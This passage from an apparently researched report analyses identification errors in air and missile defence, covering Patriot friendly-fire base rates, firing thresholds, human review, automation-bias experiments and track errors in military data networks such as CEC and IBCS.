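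Human control may be hard to add in peacetime if the designers have not allowed for it. If they choose the number of satellites assuming that interceptors will fire immediately, a 30-second pause will put some launches beyond the reach of every interceptor. The government would have to accept those gaps or pay for more satellites.

Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* reported in August 2026 that the competing companies had passed the first of four tests, and that Guetlein would wait for all four before deciding whether to build the space-based interceptors in quantity. The first stage of Golden Dome, due by 2028, will rely largely on equipment the military already owns, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*.

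### Rare attacks and common false alarms

Peaceful space launches are one example of a problem that affects all air and missile defence. Most of the objects in view are harmless, so even a tiny error rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. Whether it does depends on the base rate, the share of observed objects that are hostile.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights over 30 days in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened the areas defended by about 60 Patriot fire units (each a radar with its launchers).

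If each of the 60 units saw each of the 41,000 flights once, there were about 2.5 million chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. The Board also put the number of possible observations "in the millions". With an error rate of one in a million, the expected number of mistakes is about 2.5. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 91%.

In the war, Patriots fired on coalition aircraft in two incidents and killed three aircrew. If every unit saw every flight, that is close to one wrong shot per million observations, and most engineers would be pleased with a component that failed so rarely. Not every unit can have seen every flight, but if only six units saw each one, the rate would still be low, at about one in 120,000.

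A false alarm can end without a shot, so there may have been many more wrong labels than wrong shots. If the computer correctly labelled all nine missiles as hostile and mislabelled friendly aircraft as hostile once in every 100,000 observations, it would produce about 25 false hostile labels, and only 27% of its hostile labels would be right. At one mistake in 10,000, there would be 246 false labels and only 4% would be right, even though the computer would label friendly aircraft correctly 99.99% of the time.

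By the same figures, the odds that an object is one of the nine missiles are about 1 to 4,600 before anyone has looked at it, so a crew needs strong evidence to identify one. Together, the four clues in Ralston's example multiply the odds by 270, which would raise the probability to only about 6%. A ballistic missile's speed and path are much stronger evidence than those clues, provided the radar measures them correctly.

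The same computer's hostile labels would be more reliable in a heavier attack. With 900 enemy missiles instead of nine, and one mistake per 100,000 observations, 97% of those labels would be right. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and its crews had learned to trust the software, which would have suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, the crews faced many friendly aircraft. Whether they relied on the computer too much depends on what was flying as well as on how often the computer made mistakes.

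### Where to set the firing threshold

A crew can avoid some wrong shots by demanding stronger evidence, but they will then let more missiles through. The firing threshold is the probability of hostility above which they should fire. If W is the harm done by a wrong shot and M the harm done by a missed missile, the threshold that minimises expected harm is

W / (W + M)

If letting a missile through and shooting down the wrong object would do equal harm, the crew should fire when the object is more than 50% likely to be a missile. The threshold falls to 9% if letting a missile through would do ten times as much harm, for example because it is heading for a crowded ship. It rises to 91% if a wrong shot would do ten times as much harm, for example because the object may be an airliner and a missile would probably land in empty desert.

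Suppose the computer gives every object a threat score. Friendly aircraft average 0 and missiles average 4, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. With the flights and missiles of the Iraq war, and one judgement for each, the expected results are:

| Score needed to fire | Friendly flights fired on, out of 41,000 | Missiles missed, out of 9 |
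|---|---|---|
| 2 | 933 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 55 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 4.5 |

None of these thresholds is acceptable, and no threshold in between would be much better, so the defence needs better evidence. Adding a second sensor that is just as good and makes independent errors can cut the missed missiles from 4.5 to about 0.4, with wrong shots still at the 1.3 in the last row.

A crew whose estimate is well above or below the threshold can decide at once. If the estimate is close to the threshold, the crew would do better to wait for another radar look or an IFF reply, but when the review time runs out, it has to act on the information it has.

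After 2003 the US Army in effect set different thresholds for different kinds of target. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, Patriot crews may now engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, but typically engage ballistic missiles in automatic mode. This distinction makes sense because ballistic missiles leave less time for review and look less like airliners. But the rule protects an aircraft only if the computer classifies it as an aircraft, and in both Iraq incidents the Patriots had classified friendly aircraft as missiles.

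### A false label and a failed review

When a person has to approve each shot, a wrong shot requires two failures:

chance of a wrong shot = chance of a false hostile label × chance that review misses it

With 25 false labels over a month, a review that misses one in ten would let through 2.5 wrong shots on average, compared with 25 if there were no effective review. If a system fires with no decision time, review can't catch any mistakes, and safety depends entirely on the computer's label.

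The number of shootdowns isn't enough to tell whether to fix the computer's mislabelling or the crews' review of it. The two incidents in Iraq are equally consistent with the computer mislabelling one observation in a million with no effective review, and with it mislabelling ten in a million while the crews caught nine out of every ten mistakes.

Trials can measure the two chances separately, but they need to include realistic mistakes. Aircraft that a computer misidentifies, perhaps because they are descending steeply with a broken transponder, are likely to confuse people too. An operator who catches 95% of the obvious errors planted in a training exercise may catch far fewer of these harder ones. Trials also have to count the correct shots that reviewers block. If reviewers veto one correct hostile label in ten, about one of the nine missiles gets through.

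To catch a false label, a reviewer has to get to the track in time, check the label instead of accepting it, and have evidence that exposes the mistake. Suppose the chance of each, given the ones before it, is 90%. The reviewer then catches about 73% of false labels (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and misses about 27%.

Time pressure makes the crew less likely to check a given track. If a proper check takes 20 seconds, the crew with 53 seconds has time to check a track that appears alone, but only two of ten that appear together. The crew then misses a false label 84% of the time, even though it is as careful and well informed as before.

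Automation bias makes the reviewer less likely to check at all. If the chance of checking falls from 90% to 45%, review misses 64% of false labels. These percentages are invented to illustrate the mechanism, and measuring the effect of haste and bias takes experiments on people. In one of the Iraq shootdowns, the operator approved the computer's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him", according to a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report that Brookings quotes. Brookings also cites John Hawley, a psychologist who helped the Army study the incidents and wrote in 2017 that people are very poor at watching an automated system and stepping in when it goes wrong.

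A reviewer who sees only the computer's own picture may lack the evidence to spot a mistake, even with plenty of time and good judgement. If the chance that the evidence exposes the mistake falls from 90% to 10%, reviewers miss 92% of false labels. Even perfectly diligent reviewers would miss 90%.

A second reviewer at a headquarters helps very little if both people see the same picture. The chance of missing the mistake falls from 92% to about 90%, because the second person also has nothing that would reveal it. If the two work independently from separate evidence, and each person's evidence has the original 90% chance of exposing the mistake, both miss it only 7% of the time. A network can provide that second source of evidence, but in Iraq it often did not. The Defense Science Board found that the links and the means of matching tracks between Patriot, Aegis and airborne radars were "simply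 not there", and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

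## What experiments show about automation bias and time pressure

Psychologists can measure how often people check an automated aid and how often they follow it when it is wrong. Most of their experiments test students or members of the public on tasks much simpler than air defence. But experimenters can give one group the aid and have another group face the same events without it, which investigators of a shootdown can't do.

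### Students in a simulated cockpit

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the founding experiment, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented it to the aviation industry as a warning about cockpit design. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid gave a correct instruction for 88, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction for the other six. The experimenters had told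 the students that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and the map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of its six wrong instructions, although they could have caught every one by checking the gauges or the map. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six, and only one followed none.

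The averages also show what the aid was worth when it worked:

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct instruction | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 with no alert | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The "about 6" is what remains when the other two figures in its column are subtracted from the total.)

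The aid raised the students' overall score by five points but made them far worse at the 12 events it got wrong. If their behaviour stayed the same, such an aid would do more good than harm as long as it failed in fewer than about one event in five. That calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is reasonable for gauges but not for air defence, where a crew that follows one wrong instruction could shoot down an airliner.

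The students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94% for both alerts and instructions, so they did not follow it because of an inflated view of its accuracy. Those who said that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors of both kinds. That comparison included only 39 people, who answered the questions after the flights, so it is hard to know whether handing over responsibility caused the errors.

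### A second person and a reminder to check

Air defence crews work in teams, so Skitka ran a second experiment with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the pilot pressed the buttons, and the co-pilot helped watch the instruments while working through multiplication problems that stood in for other duties.

The pairs made as many errors as the students who worked alone. Across the whole experiment, crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six events without an alert and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, or 54%. If two people judge separately and each follows a wrong instruction 54% of the time, both should follow it only 29% of the time. Adding a second person produced no such reduction, even though both could see gauges that were always right. Either the co-pilots did not look, or they did not get the pilot to act on what they saw. The multiplication problems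 may have made this worse, although a real second operator also has other work.

Skitka's team also varied the instructions. They told one group that it could check the aid against the gauges and a second group that it had to. A third group also learned what omission and commission errors are and how people come to make them. The three groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 wrong instructions out of six. Only the third group did significantly better than the others, and it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen made no difference. Nothing the team tried reduced the number of missed events.

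Students working for course credit may care less than professionals do, but Skitka also mentions a parallel NASA simulation in which professional pilots flew in pairs and still made these errors. The simulation included no pilots flying alone, so it can't show whether the second pilot helped.

### Aids that recommend a target

Military researchers soon took up the idea of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, Cummings (2004) argued that designers should keep a person in the decision instead of automating most of it in work such as air traffic control and military command, where conditions change quickly and no aid can be perfectly reliable.

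Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested different kinds of aid in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. Eighteen people chose how to engage targets in a simulation. One aid organised the information, while the others recommended a decision. People were faster when the automation was correct and less accurate when it was wrong. The experiment used two levels of reliability. At the higher level, errors by the aids that recommended a decision reduced accuracy more than errors by the aid that organised information. At the lower level, the kind of aid made no difference.

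The sample of eighteen people is small, but the comparison is relevant to what a network sends its crews. A "hostile" label sent over a data link is closer to a recommended decision, while radar measurements and IFF replies are closer to organised information. If the result carries over to these crews, an error would do the most harm when it reaches them as a finished label from a system with a good record.

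### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) report the experiment closest to air defence identification. They asked about 9,000 adults whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, with roughly 1,000 participants in each of the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by wing taper, wing tip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each. The picture hid part of the aircraft's features in the five easier rounds and one feature completely in the five harder ones. Participants gave an answer, usually received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. The experimenters described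 the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing. Which adviser participants got and whether the advice was right were both random.

People changed their answer 23% of the time after receiving advice, and more often when the experimenters had described the adviser as well tested. People who had got every practice round wrong changed their answer in response to AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score.

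Horowitz and Kahn focused mainly on what people knew about AI. Those who knew least had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. They interpret this to mean that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and more knowledge corrects it. The rate of changing answers is a rough measure of bias because it includes people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one.

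How well people could do the task alone also matters. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, only slightly better than tossing a coin. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice from an algorithm described as extensively tested. Participants had no way of knowing that both kinds of adviser were equally likely to be wrong, regardless of how the experimenters described them.

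### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025 the same experiment was run at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. To measure automation bias, they counted how often people changed a correct answer to follow wrong AI advice. They used only the easier rounds, in which people could work out the answer from the picture.

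| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed a correct answer to follow wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| The same, as a share of all those rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated share when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The two percentages for each group differ because they are shares of different totals. The lower one is a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including the many in which the advice was right and following it could not cause an error. The table's total of 516 rounds supports this reading. Each of 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible treatments involved AI, which gives an expected total of about 524.

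The higher percentage comes from a statistical model of the 870 rounds in which the advice was wrong, adjusted for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge of and trust in AI. Since about half of the advice was wrong, excluding the rounds with correct advice roughly doubles the rate. A crew deciding how far to trust itself needs the higher figure because it estimates how often people follow advice when it is wrong. The 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians.

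Even the higher figure probably understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because when there are only two possible answers, wrong advice can mislead only someone who first chose the right one. If the cadets' first answers were right as often as during practice, wrong advice had about 200 chances to mislead them, and they changed their answer in 20 of those cases, or 10%. The same calculation gives about 35% for the civilians, who were right only about half the time during practice.

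Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for civilians, and conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. The counts make that conclusion doubtful. Cadets would have received correct AI advice in only about 258 of their 516 rounds, so the published count of 229 rejections would mean that they turned down 89% of it. The count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, leaving nothing to change. If cadets' first answers were again right in 77% of rounds, about 200 of the 229 "rejections" were agreements. The other 30 or so would be genuine rejections, out of about 60 rounds in which the advice could have corrected a mistake. On this estimate, cadets rejected useful advice about half the time, so aversion could still be a serious problem, but the published percentages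 don't measure it.

The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often is firmer. The difference remained after the model adjusted for practice scores, so greater skill at recognising the aircraft may not fully explain it. But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, and other differences between the groups could matter. The civilians came from nine countries and took part in 2022, before chatbots became widely used. The cadets had volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and 72% of them were male, compared with 43% of the civilians.

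Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may have helped, but say their experiment can't establish the cause. They point out that cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%), while civilians made almost no distinction (11.7% against 11.4%). Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible if the claims about testing are true. In this experiment the claims were unrelated to accuracy, so the cadets were also more responsive than the civilians to a reassuring label. Air defence crews hear similar assurances about their equipment, and these may be based on trials that did not include the situation they face.

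The cadets changed their answer after 6.5% of AI recommendations and 6.1% of human ones, so it made little difference whether the adviser was a computer. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a more general readiness to follow advice. If so, a crew could be about as likely to accept a mistaken identification reported by voice from another ship as the same mistake from its own computer.

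The experiment could not measure omission errors, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. It also did not involve crews, fatigue, large numbers of other tracks, or any risk that a wrong answer would kill someone. Participants always looked at the aircraft and gave an answer before receiving advice, whereas an operator at an air defence console often sees the computer's label as soon as the track appears.

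That difference in order might help explain why Skitka's students followed 65% of wrong instructions and the cadets only about 8% of wrong advice. The students received an instruction first and had to interrupt another task to check it, while the cadets had already examined the picture and had nothing else to do. The experiments differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the cause. Still, an air defence crew's situation is closer to the students' in both respects.

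### Whether haste increases reliance

The evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on computers is mixed. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice in the harder rounds, and about 4 points more likely after advice from a human analyst. The harder rounds therefore seem to have made people more open to advice of any kind. Those rounds were harder because of hidden features as well as time limits, so the result can't be attributed to time pressure alone, and taking advice may be sensible when a feature such as a wing tip is hidden.

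In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a medical study, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) varied the time limit separately. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 microscope images, and to repeat the task two weeks later with estimates from an AI system. In each session, the experts had a time limit for half of the images.

The AI improved the experts' estimates overall and offset some of the harm from time pressure. It also led them to abandon an accurate estimate for a worse one at a rate of about 7%, within the range of 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical fields. The time limit made these errors larger, because the experts moved further towards the AI's figure when they were short of time, but it did not make the errors more frequent.

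Researchers call the size of that movement the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight a person gives to advice ranges from 0, ignoring it, to 1, adopting it completely. An expert who first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. According to Rosbach and colleagues, people typically give outside advice a weight of about 0.3, although 0.5 is usually reasonable when the advice is sound and independent. In their own experiment, the AI's figure influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's first one, and its influence grew under time pressure.

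An operator who moves only partway towards a computer's estimate can still be led into a wrong shot, because firing is a yes-or-no decision. Suppose the operator thinks a track is 30% likely to be hostile, the computer puts it at 90%, and the crew fires above 65%. If the operator gives the computer's estimate a weight of 0.5, the combined estimate is 60% and the crew holds fire. If haste raises that weight to 0.6, the combined estimate rises by only six points, to 66%, and the crew fires.

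Results from other laboratories conflict. According to Rosbach and colleagues, Rice and colleagues (2008) found that people depended more on automation under time limits, while Rieger and Manzey (2022) found that they depended less. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that the effect varies with the task or its context.

This difference could come from how long a task's advice takes to use compared with how long it takes to check. If advice takes effort to read and interpret, a person in a hurry may ignore it and go with a first impression. But a hurried person is likely to accept advice that is a single word and takes much longer to check. This is probably the case in air defence, where an operator can read a label far faster than they can check it.

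The order of events could matter too, because people who see the advice before forming their own opinion may have nothing else to rely on when time runs out. An experiment could test both explanations by giving the same people the same aid and changing only the time limit, the effort of checking, or the order.

Relying more on a computer under time pressure isn't always bias. Suppose an operator working alone identifies 95% of tracks correctly with a minute for each, but only 70% with five seconds, and the computer is right 90% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, then when they disagree the operator should trust their own judgement in the first case and the computer in the second. To tell whether greater reliance under pressure is bias, researchers also need to measure how accurate people are without the aid under the same time limit.

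Rosbach and colleagues found that experts relied less on the AI if they had more professional experience or were more confident when working alone. Experts who were confident while using the AI relied on it more. An operator's confidence is therefore a poor sign of whether they have checked the label, since that confidence may come from the aid. The study covers one medical task and a small group of people, who faced a time limit but no danger.

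### When the aid is nearly always right

A more accurate aid makes fewer mistakes, but people may catch a smaller share of them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reports that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Rovira and colleagues' result with the more reliable automation is consistent with this. The likely reason is that people check less when they almost never find an error.

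The better aid can still be safer overall. Suppose one computer mislabels ten tracks in 1,000 and its crew catches half of those mistakes, so five get through. If a better computer mislabels only one in 1,000 and its crew catches one in ten mistakes, an average of 0.9 get through. The total falls by more than 80%, but the crew's chance of catching any particular mistake falls from 50% to 10%. A commander who looks only at the total will see a success and miss that an airliner already mislabelled as hostile is in more danger than before.

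Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, focus on the automation's first failure after a long run of correct performance. They distinguish two kinds of failure that an air defence crew could face: incorrect advice, which triggers automation bias, and missing advice, which exposes complacency.

For such a crew, the first failure is the most relevant and among the hardest to study. Skitka's students met 12 failures in just over an hour, so most had a chance to learn that the aid was unreliable. If an air defence computer mislabels one track in 100,000, showing one person ten natural mistakes would require a million events. At the pace of Skitka's flights, that would take about 11,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

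Experimenters avoid this by planting failures, but frequent failures make people suspicious, and a single surprise failure yields only one observation per person. If 20 operators each face one failure and all catch it, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. A convincing test would need many operators, each with long experience of the aid and no warning that it was about to fail.

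These experiments also don't reproduce conditions in which real attackers are rare. When they are as rare as they were in Iraq in 2003, a computer can be right about almost every friendly aircraft while most of its hostile labels are wrong. An operator who sees thousands of correct friendly labels may reasonably come to trust the system, and then trust a hostile label just as much, even though it is far less reliable. A participant who judges only ten aircraft can't build up trust in this way.

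The experiments show that people with reliable evidence in front of them sometimes follow a wrong instruction instead, and that a partner or a written reminder may not stop them. Cadets followed 8% of wrong advice and Skitka's students followed 65%, but neither figure is a reliable estimate of how many false labels a real crew will miss. Operators may do better because they know their equipment and understand the consequences of a wrong shot. They may do worse because the label is already on the screen when they look, they have other tracks to watch, and the computer has been right every time they have checked.

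## What trials of networks, decoys and learned classifiers show

The students Skitka tested could catch every mistake their aid made by checking it against gauges that were always right. An air defence crew has no such gauge, because the tracks and labels on its screen come from equipment that makes mistakes. The US military has spent decades trying to measure those mistakes. Most of the error rates are secret, but the causes of the errors and the testers' overall conclusions are often public.

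### Duplicate tracks and lost identities

In 1999 the US military's All Services Combat Identification Evaluation Team used an exercise to test how well air defence units from different services passed identities to whoever had to fire. The numbers are classified, but *The Single Integrated Air Picture* (Masinsin, 2000) gives the results traffic-light ratings based on how much each weakness harmed the mission.

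| Quality of the air picture | A perfect result | Harm to the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Commonality | Every unit shows a track in the same place, with the same identity, at the same time | Mixed, with different ratings over land and over water |
| Completeness | Every formation of aircraft has at least one track | Minor |
| Clarity | No formation has more tracks than aircraft | Significant |
| Continuity of identification | An identity stays with its aircraft | Significant |

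Units were better at knowing that something was there than at showing how many aircraft there were or whose they were. The ratings are the judgement of one Marine Corps major who was arguing for a better network, so they are more useful for ranking the problems than for estimating their size.

Aircraft lost their identities when they manoeuvred or dropped below a radar's coverage, because the computer dropped their tracks and gave them new ones labelled "unknown" when they reappeared. Friendly tracks also became attached to hostile groups, mostly through track swaps and wrong matches. This error was more dangerous because "weapons tight" still protects an aircraft that has lost its friendly label, but not one that has picked up a hostile label.

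Many duplicate tracks arose because radars were aligned to slightly different norths. A radar misaligned by 5 milliradians, about 0.3 degrees, places an aircraft 200 km away about 1 km to one side of its true position. At 400 km the displacement would be about 2 km, far less than the tens of kilometres that Masinsin says an error of a few milliradians can produce at long range. If a second, correctly aligned radar also tracks the aircraft, the network has two tracks 1 km apart. Both stay on the screen if the computers match only tracks within 500 metres of each other. Widening the limit to 2 km removes the duplicate, but it may also merge two real aircraft flying 1 km apart into one track.

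Small and Gresback's *Team evaluates combat identification* describes a later exercise, with nearly 2,000 participants, that focused on this kind of disagreement. In the paper's example, a radar aircraft and a drone find the same ground target but report positions a kilometre apart.

### Labels that change on the way

The network sometimes changed a correct identity into a wrong one. Link 16 can label a track "suspect", "neutral" or "assumed friend", but Link 11, an older data link still in use in 1999, had no equivalent for any of these. When a unit passed a "suspect" track from Link 16 to Link 11, the receiving crew might see it as "hostile" or "unknown", or might not see it at all.

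Differences in software had similar effects. The services had agreed on an optional change to the message that carries a ballistic missile's predicted impact point. Only some units installed it, and in one operation the units without it did not show the impact point to their operators. The Marine Corps' air operations centre could hold 250 tracks and discarded any beyond that. During an exercise off Virginia, traffic from Norfolk's airport and a nearby naval air station exceeded that number, so an operator at the centre could have missed an aircraft that another unit had detected, identified and reported correctly.

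The radio connection itself was unreliable. Masinsin reports that one ship, USS Horne, connected over Link 11 at best 80% of the time and at worst less than 15%, partly depending on the frequency. This matters most when somebody tries to correct a mistake. If each attempt to send a correction has an 80% chance of arriving, 96% of receivers will have it after two attempts. If the chance is 15%, only 56% will have it after five, and the rest will still see the wrong label.

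Operators also had to resolve conflicting identities by hand, usually by voice radio. A conflict on the screen can help a crew see that one of the labels must be wrong. But if most conflicts come from duplicate tracks, reviewing these false conflicts leaves operators less time for real ones.

### One object, one track

The Pentagon responded with the Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP), a programme to give each object in the sky exactly one track and one set of identifying data. In a briefing on the programme's purpose, its director, Fairbairn (2006), listed "duals", "swaps" and "merges" as possible causes of friendly fire. He blamed ambiguous written standards, which manufacturers had implemented differently in their software. The programme also developed a common way to measure the problem, and SIAP SE TF's *Single Integrated Air Picture Attributes* is one of a set of four technical reports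 on such measures.

Some efforts to improve track matching have worked. *Navy Interoperability*, by the naval research organisation CNA, describes how CNA analysts helped rewrite the rules that ships and aircraft use to match their tracks. The Navy installed the new rules widely in the fleet. One analyst recalls a 2004 exercise in which, after years of work on the algorithm, he first saw several tracks on the same object merge into one. His account shows that better matching can remove duplicates, but not how often the new rules merged tracks that should have stayed apart.

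SIAP's funding then fell from $12.9 million to $1.8 million, and a U.S. Air Force budget document for fiscal 2012 states that the service no longer had any requirement for the programme. The goal of one track per object remained in the Navy's CEC and in a newer Army network.

### CEC after twenty years

In theory, CEC should have avoided many of the faults of 1999, because it pools radar measurements instead of finished tracks. Masinsin claimed that CEC could keep the right label on each aircraft even in a close dogfight, without the track swaps that were frequent on ordinary data links.

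The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), judges whether military equipment works in realistic conditions. It calls a system "effective" if ordinary crews can accomplish the mission with it, and "suitable" if it is reliable and practical to operate. Its verdicts on CEC have varied with the version and the ship or aircraft carrying it.

In 2013 DOT&E judged the version on the Navy's new E-2D radar aircraft suitable but not effective, and found that it performed worse than the version on the older aircraft the E-2D was replacing. A poor connection to the aircraft wastes some of the early warning that a distant sensor can give. The Navy tested the aircraft again in 2019 but did not follow the approved plan. DOT&E found signs that the Navy had corrected some of the faults, but said the test was inadequate to reach a verdict.

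Results on ships were better. DOT&E's fiscal 2017 entry, *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)*, reported preliminary signs that CEC remained effective and suitable on ships with the version of Aegis then being tested. The Navy has since installed newer Aegis software, and there is little evidence of how CEC performs with it. DOT&E found a test that began in July 2023 inadequate to judge the combination's effectiveness. The following year's entry, also titled *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)*, reported that the Navy then ran no operational test of CEC on Aegis ships.

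In the most recent attempt, in March 2025, the cruiser USS Chosin tracked targets together with the destroyer USS Mustin, but mechanical and electrical problems aboard Chosin cut the test short. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) states that there are still not enough data to judge whether CEC is effective on these ships, on the newest class of aircraft carrier or on the Zumwalt class of destroyers. The Navy now expects to finish the tests in fiscal 2028, although it declared CEC fully operational in 2005.

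Ships have used CEC for years, and having too little data does not mean that it performs badly. But the delay matters because a network can work with one combination of equipment and fail with another. CEC has to exchange tracks with three different combat systems on Navy ships, and each can mishandle a correct track. A good result from 2017 is therefore weak evidence of how CEC will perform on a ship with new software. USS Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class as Chosin, had faults in CEC and IFF when it shot down a US Navy jet in December 2024.

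### The Army's new network

The Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) connects Patriot radars, Patriot launchers and smaller Sentinel radars to shared command posts. A crew can now see an object through another crew's radar, which addresses the isolation that the Defense Science Board found in Iraq.

An early exercise with the Marine Corps gave encouraging results. Shephard Media's *Northrop's IBCS tested in joint environment* reports that IBCS kept tracks when individual sensors lost them, separated closely spaced objects and corrected radar misalignment. These capabilities address three of the main problems in the 1999 exercise. It also reports that a dozen aircraft were identified as friend or foe. Even if all twelve identifications were correct, the true error rate could be as high as 22% at the 95% confidence level.

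The manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, reports 32 successes in 32 flight tests since 2015 in a press release carried in ASDNews' *Integrated Battle Command System Proves Performance in Flight Test* (2025). Sherman (2025), in *IBCS coordinates cruise missile intercepts in key follow-on operational test*, reports that soldiers used the system in October 2025 to shoot down two manoeuvring cruise missiles in what the Army called a "contested environment".

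With no failures in 32 tests, the true failure rate is probably below 9%, but that is mainly the rate of failing to detect, track and hit a real target. Such flight tests can show how often the system would label an airliner as a missile only if harmless aircraft are also in view and testers count the mistakes. To show with 95% confidence that wrong shots would be rarer than the rough figure of one per million observations in Iraq, testers would need about three million observations of friendly aircraft without a mistake.

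DOT&E has published much less about IBCS than the manufacturer has. It completed its main assessment in March 2023 and classified it. In its fiscal 2024 entry, *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, DOT&E left that assessment unchanged and asked the Army to finish correcting the deficiencies and demonstrate the corrections.

The follow-up test began in June 2025 at White Sands, New Mexico. Live missiles and aircraft can represent only a small attack, so the plan relied on simulated threats for larger ones. The Army could not fix all the simulation's problems before the test began, so DOT&E expected to repeat part of the test in early 2026. It expected to publish its conclusions in another classified report. The result will influence whether the Army gives IBCS to Patriot battalions and sends it to Europe and the Pacific. According to the manufacturer's press release, the equipment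 was already on its way there in October 2025.

The Army's Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor, a new radar for the same network, has had similar trouble. DOT&E judged it "not currently suitable" because it was unreliable and took too long to set up and take down. The tests gave useful evidence about how well it handles aircraft and cruise missiles, but none about ballistic missiles, because DOT&E rejected the simulation that represented them. The network must tell ballistic missiles from the other targets, and the tests can't show how well the radar would help it do so.

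### How deception affects a network

All these errors happened without enemy action. False tracks can also come from patches of turbulent air, which Masinsin describes as producing an echo like that of a small aircraft moving at about 60 knots. Designers can remove most of these tracks by filtering out slow objects, but the filter may also remove a small drone.

Decoys add to these errors because they are physical objects that return real echoes, so several radars can detect one and agree on its position. Their agreement confirms that an object is there, but not what it is. Only a sensor that measures a property the decoy doesn't imitate can identify it as a decoy.

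Jamming means transmitting radio energy to hide real echoes or create false ones. A jammed radar may still be able to measure the direction of the jammer, even if it can't measure the distance. Two radars in different places can then combine their measurements to locate the jammer where their lines of sight cross.

With several jammers, the same method creates false positions. If two radars each see two jammers, their lines of sight cross at four points, two of which are false. With five jammers there are 25 crossings, of which 20 are false. A third radar can rule out most of the false ones, because its lines of sight will rarely pass through them.

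A false transmission imitates a message, such as an IFF reply or a position broadcast. If it gives a false position for a ship or aircraft, a radar that covers the area can contradict it. Radar is less help when a real aircraft sends a false identity, because the position will be correct. A false track inserted by hacking into the network could be even harder to detect, because it may reach other crews with an identity already assigned and no measurements to support it. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, its review of fiscal 2025, warns that the American missile defence system has many openings for cyber-attack, and that nobody has rigorously tested the whole system against one in realistic conditions.

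There is little public evidence on jamming. In June 2025 a Patriot with new software detected, classified and destroyed a manoeuvring aerial target that carried jamming equipment. This is good evidence that the software can cope with some jamming, but it was one developmental test, and DOT&E reports that missile defence trials in general have included too little variety of electronic attack.

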